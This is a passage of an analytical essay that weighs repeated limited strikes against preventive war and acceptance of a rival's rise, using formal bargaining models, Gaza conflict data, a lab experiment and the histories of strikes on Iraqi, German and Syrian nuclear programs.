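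The model in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) centers on a state that can observe a rival's nuclear program only imperfectly. If the two reach no deal, the state watches the program and attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. Much then depends on luck, since neither side controls when the program makes progress or when the state finds out. The rival may get the bomb by surprise, or the state may go to war over a program that was further from success than it seemed. Once the rival has the bomb, the state could still attack, but it does better to offer a deal. Bas and Coe prove in an online appendix that in every later period the state offers the rival as much as it could expect from fighting, the rival accepts, and no war occurs.

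Bas and Coe's most awkward conclusion for a repeated-strike policy is that efforts to delay nuclear programs or monitor them better may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a government is less likely to attack early if it believes it has more time or can monitor the program well, so a rival risks less by starting one. Bas and Coe also report that a program's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain most of what happened between states seeking the bomb and states that might have attacked them. If so, an assessor may learn more from the state of the program and the quality of the intelligence than from either side's general resolve.

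### How each side responded in Gaza, 2007 to 2018

The most detailed measurements of how two sides respond to each other's attacks also come from Gaza. *Deterrence Through Response Curves* (Berman, Khadka and colleagues, 2024) uses daily United Nations security reports that record attacks to within five minutes. From June 2007 to the end of 2018, the reports list more than 10,000 Israeli airstrikes, more than 10,000 rockets from Gaza, and the deaths of 3,522 Gazans and 38 Israelis.

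Berman and colleagues left out Israel's three major operations and ended their estimates at mid-December 2017, when confrontations at the border fence began to change the conflict. They grouped the remaining attacks into episodes, ending an episode when 48 hours passed without an attack. This gave 1,168 episodes, half shorter than five hours. The median pause between episodes was about five days. To measure damage, they estimated how many casualties each type of weapon usually causes, counting an injury as a fifth of a death. They used expected damage instead of actual casualties because they assumed that each side responds to what the other intended.

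A response curve shows how much damage a side inflicts, on average, after suffering a given amount. The average combines the chance that the side responds with the size of its response. The curves for Israel and Gaza both slope upward, so each side hit back harder after suffering more damage, which gave both a reason to keep their attacks small. But the slopes were shallow enough for violence to die down. In the simplest estimate, each extra unit of damage to Israel led to about 5.4 extra units of damage to Gaza, and each extra unit of damage to Gaza led to about 0.028 extra units of damage to Israel. Multiplying the two shows that only about 15 percent of any extra violence remained after both sides had responded.

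However, the violence did not fall to zero. Even a side that had suffered no damage sometimes attacked, and the curves cross at a low but positive level of damage, about 0.15 units to Gaza and 0.015 to Israel per turn. Berman and colleagues call this incomplete deterrence. It lies between Gibilisco's deterrence equilibrium and unchecked build-up. Both sides often left attacks unanswered, as they would if they were randomizing. Only Israel attacked in 32 percent of the episodes, and only Gazan groups did in 14 percent.

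Gazan groups responded to the Israeli attack before last about as strongly as to the latest one, which contradicts the assumption in the simple version of the model that only the latest mattered. Adding the earlier attacks hardly moved the point where the curves cross, so the estimate of the usual level of violence seems more reliable than the account of how each exchange unfolded.

After each of the three major operations, in 2008–2009, 2012 and 2014, Gazan groups did less damage in response to any given Israeli attack, though the change after the first operation was not statistically significant. Israel's response to Gazan attacks did not change significantly. Gazan groups attacked a total of 547 times in the 30-day windows before the operations and 258 times in the 30-day windows afterward. The routine exchanges between operations seem to have had no such effect, which Berman and colleagues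 take as evidence that everyday strikes were not wearing down the other side's capacity. This supports Inbar and Shamir's preference for large, occasional operations, although a comparison of three before-and-after pairs can't separate the effect of destroying weapons from the effects of other changes at the same time.

The findings on defense are less settled. In their April 2024 draft, Berman and colleagues were surprised to find that Iron Dome had not shifted the Gazan curve at all. In their December 2024 version, they found that Israeli missile defense had made the Gazan response less aggressive, as their theory predicted. Because the estimate changed this much in eight months, it gives little help in deciding whether defenses could reduce the need for strikes.

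Almost four years passed between the first and second large operations, about 19 months between the second and third, and nearly seven years before the next one in 2021. Gibilisco's cycle would produce irregular gaps like these, but so would many other processes, and three gaps are too few to show which process produced them. Lieberman (2025), in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, counts the same operations as failures, arguing that Israel did not deter Hamas in 2008–2009, 2012, 2014, 2021 or 2023. Both accounts can be true, because an operation may reduce the violence for a few years and still leave the other side willing to start the next round.

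Response curves also measure the fire that the two sides exchanged, and Hamas could hold its fire while it rebuilt. According to Berman and colleagues, Hamas apparently began preparing in 2021 for the October 7 attack, and for two years hid that it no longer thought the costs of a large attack outweighed the benefits. They speculate that Hamas's leaders feared a peace agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia, or believed that their tunnels and fighters would deter or withstand an invasion. Either would have changed what Hamas stood to gain or lose without changing its visible behavior. Several quiet years therefore do not prove that a target has given up, because a target planning a surprise would also take care to appear quiet.

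## Comparing limited strikes with full war and with acceptance

In Gibilisco's game, the government can only attack or wait. A real government can also fight a full war to end the threat for good. Limited strikes, which slow the rival's rise, make sense only if they are better than both fighting a full war and accepting that rise.

### The condition for preventive war

The earlier two-year example of a preventive war has a general form. Let the prize be worth 1 in each of two periods. If the declining state fights now, it can expect a share p of the prize in both periods, and it pays a war cost of w. If it waits, the rival can concede at most the whole of today's prize, and by the second period the declining state's share has dropped by Δ. With a discount factor of δ, war is worth p + δp − w, and waiting is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ). The declining state therefore fights if:

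δΔ > 1 − p + w

The left side is the future loss, discounted to today. The right side is the most the rival can add to the declining state's share today, plus the war losses that waiting avoids. If δ is 0.9, p is 0.7 and w is 0.1, the declining state does better by going to war once Δ exceeds 0.44. The condition leaves out losses from a later war. If the rival stood to lose 0.1 in a later war, it would concede that much more to avoid one, and the threshold would rise to 0.54.

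Now suppose Δ is 0.6, and limited strikes with a total cost of g would cut it to 0.3.

| Option | First period | Second period, discounted | Cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the rise | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Full war | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 1.23 |
| Limited strikes | 1 | 0.36 | g | 1.36 − g |

Limited strikes are better than acceptance if their cost, g, is below 0.27, but they are better than war, and so remove the incentive for it, only if g is below 0.13. Anyone who compares strikes only with acceptance would therefore approve a cost up to about twice what is justified. The totals for acceptance and strikes also assume that the rival concedes the whole first prize. A rival that concedes just enough to prevent war keeps the savings for itself.

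A declining state's choice depends on the loss it expects, which may differ from the loss it later suffers. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) model a new weapon that each side has some chance of acquiring in each period. They apply the model to President Truman, who wrote himself a note in June 1946 about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin but did nothing to stop the Soviet program. They attribute his hesitation partly to an expectation that the Soviets would need a long time to copy the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one three years after Truman's note.

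### How limited conflict can prevent a war

*Hassling* (Schram 2021) argues that low-level conflict, which many officials and scholars regard as a step toward war, can prevent one. It considers cases where the commitment problem rules out any peaceful bargain and the declining state would otherwise go to war. If that state can instead weaken its rival through limited attacks, or "hassling", the power shift shrinks until the rival can make an offer large enough to prevent war. Both sides can be better off because they avoid the greater destruction of a war. An earlier working paper, *When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020), compares hassling to a steam valve.

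Schram's 2021 article examines Israel's single strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007, American operations in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The two long campaigns both ended in the kind of war that hassling is supposed to prevent, when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Hassling may have postponed those wars by years, but the cases give little reason to think that it can replace war indefinitely.

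### What it costs to keep up

The two-period example makes limited strikes look better than they would in a long rivalry. *Hassling as Money Burning* (Liu 2021) gives the condition for a dispute that never ends. The loss then recurs in every later period, so its weight is δ/(1 − δ) instead of δ. When δ is 0.9, the weight is 9 instead of 0.9, and war becomes worthwhile once Δ passes about 0.044. Strikes that cut Δ from 0.6 to 0.3 would no longer remove the incentive for war, because they would have to prevent nearly all of the rival's growth to do so.

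Suppose they do, and the declining state keeps its share of 0.7 forever by striking every s periods at a cost of c each time. By the formula given earlier, the strikes cost c/(1 − δ^s) in total. A war costs w once. The strikes are therefore cheaper than war only if:

c < w(1 − δ^s)

With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, repeated strikes cost less in total than a war only if each strike costs less than 10 percent as much as the war when the attacker strikes every period, 19 percent when it strikes every two periods, and 41 percent when it strikes every five.

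Comparing strikes with acceptance gives a different limit on the cost of each strike. If Δ is 0.6, accepting the rise yields at most 1 now and 0.1 in every later period, for a total of 1.9. Holding a share of 0.7 forever is worth 7, so strikes in every period are better than acceptance if each costs less than 0.51. But if a war would cost only 0.1, strikes are better than war only if each costs less than 0.01. Once a war would cost more than 5.1, the declining state prefers acceptance to war, and the limit for each strike is 0.51. Against a major power, acceptance will usually be the relevant comparison.

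These figures assume that each side's share follows its chance of winning a war. A rival that knows the other state will never fight could demand more, so acceptance may be worth less than 1.9.

Bas and Coe left limited attacks out of their model because they thought the choice between a limited attack and a war depended only on relative cost-effectiveness. They noted that a limited attack would presumably be less destructive, but the attacker might have to repeat it.

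### Conflict that spoils the prize

Schram argues that limited conflict prevents war by weakening the rival. Liu describes a mechanism that works even if the rival loses no strength. Two states have the capacity for low-level violence, and they can abolish that capacity only together. If they keep it and then fight a war, the violence continues afterward, as when guerrillas fight on after a government has fallen. The violence destroys part of what the winner gains, so war is less tempting. Liu calls this "money burning" because the states deliberately keep a wasteful practice.

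In the endless dispute with a Δ of 0.3, war is worth 6.9 to the declining state, and waiting is worth at most 4.6. If lingering violence would destroy more than about a third of the prize in every period after a war, the value of war falls below 4.6 and the two states can settle. Liu assumes that the cost of keeping the capacity for violence in peacetime is small.

This mechanism gives little support to a repeated-strike policy. It depends on violence that the winner of a war could not stop, whereas an air campaign by the winner would end with the victory. In Liu's model, the two states end the violence once the power shift is over, because it is pure waste after that. A program that recovers after every strike keeps threatening a new power shift, so the states would never reach the point where they end the violence.

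### When a better ability to strike backfires

*When Deterrence Fails* deals with a rival that decides how much to invest in its program without knowing how well the attacker can strike. The attacker's ability has a public part, such as its past operations, and a private part, such as a secret weapon or its willingness to use one. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance makes the attacker a weak or a strong striker, and only the attacker learns which. A strong striker pays less for the same damage.
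2. The rival chooses how much to invest, and the attacker sees the amount.
3. The attacker accepts the investment, reduces it by limited strikes, or goes to war, which ends the game.
4. If there is no war, the attacker offers the rival a share of the prize.
5. The rival accepts the offer or fights with whatever strength it has left.

At the end, the attacker always offers just enough to avoid a war, so the outcome depends on the earlier choices. A state that can easily undo an investment has less need to go to war over it, so a strong striker tolerates a larger investment than a weak one. The rival can avoid war by investing only up to the weak striker's limit, or it can invest up to the strong striker's limit and face war if the attacker turns out to be weak.

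Schram shows two ways that a public improvement in the ability to strike can hurt the attacker, and gives a numerical example of each. In the table, an investment of 0.1 raises the rival's chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points unless strikes undo it.

| | Predictability, before | Predictability, after | Emboldening, before | Emboldening, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak striker's limit | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.65 |
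| Strong striker's limit | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.825 |
| Rival's investment | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
| Chance of war | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Strong striker's payoff | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

In the predictability example, the improvement brings the two limits closer together. A strong striker had profited from the rival's fear that the striker was weak and would therefore go to war. Once the two types behave almost alike, the rival can invest more without risking war. In the emboldening example, the limits move apart. The bold investment now offers so much that the rival accepts a one-in-five chance of war. Because the strikes that follow are heavier, the rival's expected payoff falls from about 0.40 to 0.24, but caution would have left it with only 0.17.

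Schram's main case of emboldening is Iraq. In December 1998, after Iraq had turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed its weapons facilities for four days. Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct inspections, and in 2003 the United States invaded. After his capture, he told an FBI interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another American strike, and that he had feared a strike less than he feared Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. In a conversation recorded before the war, an adviser predicted that the Americans would again use air strikes instead of troops. These statements fit the theory, but Schram concedes that nobody can know how Saddam would have behaved if the United States had been worse at limited strikes. The attacks of September 2001 also made Washington more willing to invade, for reasons unrelated to its skill at bombing.

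In Schram's model, a better ability to strike doesn't backfire if the improvement stays secret or also makes the attacker stronger in a full war. Schram adds that a state able to destroy programs reliably, with almost no loss to itself, might discourage rivals from starting them. Most proposals for repeated strikes claim a lesser ability than this, and they say publicly that the response will stay limited, which emboldens a rival who believes it.

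*Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram 2023) shows that hidden strength can also make war less likely. In one example, the weaker type of state gets 0.05 from limited action and 0.1 from war, while the stronger type gets 0.3 and 0.2. Only the weaker type goes to war, because the stronger type gains more from limited action. An assessor who hears that an attacker has secretly become more capable therefore can't tell whether war is more likely without knowing which option the new capability improves most.

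The result changes again when the rival has private information. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder consider a rising state whose aims the declining state does not know. They find that having limited responses available prevents war and lets a rising state with benign aims demonstrate them by holding back. Together, the two models suggest that limited strikes are most useful when the attacker's abilities are well understood and the rival's intentions are in doubt.

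### Preventive war in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested how people behave when in theory they should fight. They had 470 students in Nanjing play a two-stage game for 20 rounds. In each stage, a "rising" player offered a "declining" player part of a 10-token pie, and the declining player accepted or fought. A fight at either stage was for all 20 tokens and cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 percent chance in the second.

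In this baseline game, the declining player could expect 11 tokens on average from fighting at once (80 percent of 20, minus 5). The rising player could hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and had no reason to give any in the second, so theory predicts war every time. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Version of the game | Declining player's expected gain from fighting at once | Prediction | First-stage wars |
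| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding second-stage offers | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in every round | 11 | War | 37.4% |
| War costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| War costs 1 token | 15 | War | 71.8% |

The differences mostly go in the predicted direction but are much smaller than predicted. Lowering the payoff from fighting from just above the limit to just below it reduced the rate of war by about 16 percentage points, whereas theory predicts a drop from 100 percent to zero. Limited strikes that bring Δ barely below the threshold may also leave a substantial chance of war. Raising the cost of war to 9 tokens had a larger effect, and wars had almost disappeared by the later rounds.

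The "smaller shift" version does not cleanly isolate the effect of the shift's size, because Abbink and colleagues reduced the shift by lowering the declining player's first-stage chance of winning, which also made fighting at once less profitable. In their game, a fight in the second stage cancels the first-stage offer, so the condition for war depends on the first-stage odds and the cost of fighting. Students may have fought less just because fighting earned them less.

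Binding offers helped less than the theory of the commitment problem implies, largely because rising players often offered too little. In 42 percent of cases they offered fewer than the 11 tokens needed in total, and declining players fought in 60 percent of those cases, compared with 32 percent when the offer was sufficient. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a similar commitment, in which the United States would promise not to overrun its adversaries if AI gave it the power to do so. To make the promise credible, the United States could send costly signals of its intentions or take steps that would make overrunning them difficult or impossible. The experiment suggests that such a promise must also be generous enough, even if everyone believes it.

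Letting players chat reduced wars by almost half, although no message was binding. It raised the rising player's average payoff from 3.7 to 6.4 tokens and did not significantly change the declining player's. Talking was therefore an easy alternative to force, at least among students playing for about ten dollars. Players could not launch limited strikes, so the experiment tests the choice between war and acceptance but not the claim that hassling prevents war.

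### What changes when strikes recur without end

Schram's game has only one round of strikes, so the attacker's ability and willingness to strike can stay secret throughout. Under a repeated-strike policy, the rival learns something about both from every strike. Schram notes that a fully informed rival would always invest exactly up to the attacker's limit, where strikes are worth no more to the attacker than war. An attacker that has struck several times should therefore expect the benefits of avoiding war to go to the rival. It could hide its ability by striking less hard, but that would delay the rival's program less.

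The models also treat a full war as final, which makes war look better than it is. If a defeated rival could rebuild in ten periods, the attacker would have to fight again each time it did. Each strike could then cost up to 29 percent as much as a war, and striking every two periods would still cost less overall. If one war ended the program permanently, the limit would be 19 percent.

The risk of escalation matters more when the alternative to strikes is accepting the rival's rise than when it is war. If the government would otherwise go to war, a 5 percent risk of war with each strike only lowers the cost limit for strikes every two periods from 19 to 18 percent of the cost of a war. But the same risk can make strikes worse than acceptance. In the example with a Δ of 0.6, if a war would cost 20, strikes in every period would be worse than acceptance if each carried more than about a 3 percent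 risk of war, even if the strikes themselves cost nothing.

Bas and Coe find that states are more likely to fight a preventive war now if they think a later war is likely. In the standard models, the balance of power always shifts toward the same state, but Bas and Coe let either side acquire the new weapon, so each may fear a future war as well as a bad peace. A government that expects one of its later strikes to escalate into war therefore has a reason to go to war before the rival recovers again.

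## Checking the estimate against nuclear programs struck before 2025

The examples so far have mostly used invented numbers for the setback and the target's response. Governments have attacked real nuclear programs more than a dozen times since 1942, and in some cases the target's own scientists have since described what followed. Iraq is the most informative case, because Iran, Israel and the United States attacked its program in five episodes between 1980 and 1998. None of them planned the attacks as a policy of repeated strikes, and their aims differed. But the record includes a recovery that an attacker missed and strikes on a program that had already stopped.

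### How often strikes have caused a delay

The broadest evidence is *Attacking the Atom*, the study of 16 attacks mentioned earlier. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain that they gathered every case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities. They counted attacks that a government had authorized to delay a rival's bomb. They then asked whether each attack had set back the target's ability to build one, either directly, by destroying something the program needed, or indirectly, by making foreign suppliers unwilling to help.

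They found that peacetime strikes had caused a modest delay and that wartime strikes had been less effective, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. The peacetime result is based on only two cases, Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The whole sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on the programs of just four non-nuclear states: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

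Attackers also choose their targets, which may make strikes look more effective than they are. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined strikes that governments carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that governments attack when they fear what a rival would do with the bomb, and that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation does not generally deter them. But Fuhrmann reports that the United States did not strike Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. If attackers avoid the most dangerous targets, we can learn little from their past strikes about how strikes on those targets would turn out.

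### What Israel destroyed at Osirak

A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor produces, or highly enriched uranium. In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold it Osirak, a 70-megawatt research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium.

Attackers hit Iraq's Osiraq reactor project three times before the reactor ran. In April 1979, explosions in France damaged the reactor cores awaiting shipment. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* attributes this sabotage to Israeli agents. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian jets caused minor damage. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin told the public that Israel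 had struck "now, not later, because later may be too late", according to CNAS's *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012).

Two months after Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor, the US State Department's intelligence branch judged that the attack had set Iraq back "temporarily" and might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). In 2002, former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

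Such estimates compare two dates that nobody could observe: when Iraq would have had a bomb if Israel had not struck Osirak, and when its later program would have produced one without the 1991 war. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the later program, estimated in 1990 that it would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

The table shows the setback implied by each estimate of Osirak's output that Reiter collected. The calculations assume that Osirak would have started at the start of 1982, that Iraq would have evaded every inspection, and that the later program would have had its uranium at the start of 1994. They also assume that a bomb takes 5 kilograms of plutonium, the amount needed for the most sophisticated designs, which Iraq may not have been able to build.

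| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb | Implied setback from the strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | 8 kg | 8 months | 11 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months | 11 years |
| Iraq (1979) | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 9.5 years |
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years | 7 years |
| US Congressional Research Service (1981) | not given | 10 to 30 years | 2 years to minus 18 years |

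Even with the same assumptions about inspections, the strike could have delayed Iraq by 11 years or sped it up by 18. The figures also cover only the material for a bomb, and Iraqi scientists had not solved several weapon design problems by 1991. Reiter therefore doubts that Iraq could have had a working bomb before the Gulf War, even with plenty of plutonium.

### The dispute over the strike

Reiter argues that Iraq could not have diverted plutonium from Osirak without France finding out. French technicians worked there continuously, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit every two to four weeks. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods. It would also have used much more fuel than research did, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped deliveries. He thinks the strike destroyed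 a reactor that would probably never have supplied plutonium for a bomb.

Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter calls the raid's best defender, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into problems it could not overcome. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, likewise thought the strike delayed Iraq just long enough to keep it from having a bomb during the Gulf War. But Tamsett assumed that Osirak could produce 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 is also weak evidence that the strike worked if Iraq would have failed anyway.

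The critics may put too much faith in the inspections. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors away from the reactor for a few months after the Iranian raid, although some French technicians stayed and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. French management of the reactor was due to end in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. After that, the main safeguard would have been Iraq's need for French fuel. It would probably have been a strong safeguard, since France had decided by the end of 1981 to supply only a fuel less useful for making plutonium. Reiter found no solid evidence that the raid caused this decision.

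*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the strike had mixed effects. It led Iraq to start a secret weapons program where none had existed, but it also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb ten years later. In a passage quoted by Carpenter and Grufman, Braut-Hegghammer considers the "transformation and intensification of Iraq's efforts" the most important effect.

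This account can be reconciled with reports that Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb, because Iraq did not yet have a program that could produce one. Reiter writes that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. But before the strike, Iraq's effort was "directionless and disorganized", in Braut-Hegghammer's words, and Saddam had not secured the budget or organization it needed. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* adds that the attack gave Iraqi supporters of a weapons program the chance to persuade him.

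The critics have the better case that the Osirak strike was not what kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, goes further, saying there is no evidence that it delayed the program at all. It is less certain that the strike left Israel worse off in the long run, because Saddam might have started a secret program anyway once he realized that Osirak could not give him a bomb. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks Saddam would probably have started later.

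### How Iraq's program recovered

Saddam had imprisoned Jafar on suspicion of working with the opposition. In September 1981 he brought him back to work on the bomb, and Jafar later took charge of the program. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, or about 17 times as many scientists and 25 times as much money. Modern War Institute gives a tenfold increase in both at Tuwaitha, the site near Baghdad where Osirak stood. Neither estimate is certain, because much of what is known about the program comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several weapons inspectors and other Iraqis accused of exaggerating or of overstating his role.

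Output did not grow nearly as fast as spending. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. It was also trying an older enrichment method that uses magnets. In 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, Iraq began planning a secret reactor, but it never got past theoretical studies and apparently dropped the project in 1988.

The new program was slow, but it might eventually have produced far more than Osirak. Iraq's 1979 estimate implied that Osirak would produce enough plutonium for one bomb every two and a half years. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that, without the war, the enrichment program would have yielded enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997. A strike can delay the first bomb but leave the rival with a larger arsenal later.

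Iraq also hid the program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak lay in ruins. Soviet intelligence officers advised Iraq on how to disguise and disperse its new facilities. Israel was unaware of the new effort for most of the 1980s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). A repeated-strike policy would have failed in those years because nobody noticed the recovery that would have triggered the next strike.

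### The 1991 war and the inspections

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to the next round of attacks. Before the fighting began, Iraq tried to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France had supplied for Osirak, but failed. Over 43 days in early 1991, the American-led coalition carried out nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Reiter (2006) writes in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* that the attacks generally hit their targets, whereas Fuhrmann says that many bombs missed.

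More seriously, the coalition did not know about most of the program. An official American review quoted by Reiter found that the air campaign had hit "only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets". The bombing heavily damaged the facilities at Tuwaitha but left some secret facilities untouched.

After the war, United Nations inspectors with the authority to dismantle the program found and destroyed equipment that the bombing had missed. Saddam then ended the nuclear program. Military defeat, sanctions and inspections came at about the same time, so the effect of each is impossible to measure. But bombing alone would have left Iraq with much of its equipment and most of its specialists. The 1981 strike had also left Iraq with its specialists.

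### Strikes on a program that had stopped

On January 17, 1993, the US Navy fired missiles at an enrichment facility at Zaafaraniyah that had survived the Gulf War largely intact. The United States wanted to punish Iraq for not fully cooperating with inspectors. Fuhrmann says the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's magnetic enrichment program. Reiter, however, describes Iraq's weapons programs as dormant by then. If Reiter is right, the strike may have made a restart harder, but it caused no immediate setback because Iraq was not making progress toward a bomb.

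Only one target of the American and British bombing in December 1998 seems to have had any connection to nuclear work. It was a plant with machine tools that Iraq could have used to develop centrifuges. Reiter notes that Iraq no longer had any nuclear, biological or chemical weapons programs by the time of the 2003 invasion.

Foreign intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's programs. Israel failed to notice a growing program in the 1980s, and the United States went to war in 2003 over one that had ended.

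### Norway: repeated attacks on one plant

The Allied attacks on Norwegian heavy water during the Second World War are the closest match to a repeated-strike policy. German scientists needed heavy water to run an experimental reactor, and the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway was their only source. A British commando raid failed in 1942, but the Allies kept attacking. In November 1943 their aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. Germany gave up on the site and tried to ship the heavy water and related equipment out of Norway in 1944, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

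Each delay was short, but Germany could not get heavy water elsewhere while it waited for repairs. The Allies also had help from the Norwegian resistance. Above all, they needed to hold Germany back only until they won the war, while a government that uses repeated strikes instead of war has no such end date.

The attacks may nevertheless have done little to delay a German bomb. Reiter argues that scientific and other errors would probably have kept Germany from coming close to one in the time available. Whether the series counts as a success or a waste therefore depends on whether the measure is the loss of heavy water or the delay to the bomb.

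### Syria: a reactor that was not rebuilt

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria that North Korea was helping to build. The reactor had not started operating. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more about the reactor, and did not rebuild. The Arms Control Association suggests that Syria lacked the scientific capacity to do so.

Defenders of preventive strikes can reasonably claim Syria as a success, but it is hard to say how long the strike's effect would have lasted without the civil war that broke out in 2011, which would have made any new reactor much harder to build and protect. The war cannot explain why Syria did not rebuild in the three and a half years between the strike and the start of the war. Syria's dependence on foreign help and the risk of another strike are more likely reasons.

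### Why some programs recovered

The outcomes differed with what each country could replace, hide and build for itself, and with who could enter its facilities afterward.

| Program | Replacements from abroad | Hidden sites | Specialists of its own | Outsiders with access | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1942–1944 | No other source of heavy water | None that could replace the plant | Many | Norwegian resistance | No bomb before defeat |
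| Iraq after 1981 | No reactor, but enrichment equipment | Many | Many | IAEA inspectors at declared sites | Larger program |
| Iraq after 1991 | Limited by sanctions | Some survived the bombing | Many | UN inspectors who could destroy equipment | Program ended |
| Syria after 2007 | No known replacement for the reactor | None confirmed | Few | No lasting inspections | Not rebuilt |

**Foreign supply** mattered most when the program needed something that few countries would sell. France's refusal to rebuild Osirak effectively closed off the plutonium route, but Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany, a magnetic enrichment facility from Yugoslavia, and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that a strike can "stigmatize" a program and scare off suppliers, as it did with France. Iraq's other purchases show that this may not deter sellers who do not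 know the program still exists.

Hidden sites limited the 1991 bombing much more than a lack of firepower did. Iraq built them after the 1981 strike on Osirak, so the first attack made the second less effective. In the terms used earlier, the shrinkage factor r can be well below 1 after a single strike. Governments that had not been attacked could also learn from Osirak to hide their sites. Reiter reports that the US Air Force opposed strikes on North Korea as early as 1993 because it feared it did not know where important parts of the program were.

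Iraq's specialists enabled it to change methods after it lost the reactor. But having them did not guarantee recovery, since Iraq still had them when it gave up its program in the 1990s. Before the 1981 raid, attackers, probably Israeli agents, killed three people working on the program. The Arms Control Association judges that the killings had no material effect on it.

The clearest difference between Iraq's two recoveries is how much access inspectors had after the strikes. During the 1980s, inspectors checked what Iraq declared while weapons work went on elsewhere. After 1991, they could look for undeclared equipment and destroy it. Syria did not rebuild even though it had no such inspections, so they are not always necessary, but Syria had much less capacity than Iraq to start again.

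In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer proposes that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it. One that is partway to making its own bomb material may either give up or continue. A state that can already make the material can rebuild faster and has more invested in the program, so an attack may speed it up. Syria fits this pattern, but Iraq fits less clearly. Iraq's program was in disarray in 1981, yet the country built a much larger one afterward, perhaps because it had the money and specialists that Syria lacked.

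Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes are "a lasting solution" and recommends addressing the target's security concerns as well. According to the Arms Control Association's article, repeated attacks may slow a program but cannot end it unless the target gives up or inspectors finish the job. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded in 2012 that strikes on Iran were unlikely to work because its facilities were spread out, some might be secret, and it had the specialists to rebuild quickly without much foreign help.

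## Checking the estimate against the strikes on Iran, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025, 13 years after Fuhrmann and Kreps gave these reasons for doubt, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. They attacked Iran again eight months later, and American forces have continued with smaller strikes since. The attackers had aims besides delaying the nuclear program, but this is the closest any campaign has come to a repeated-strike policy since the Allied attacks on Norwegian heavy water.

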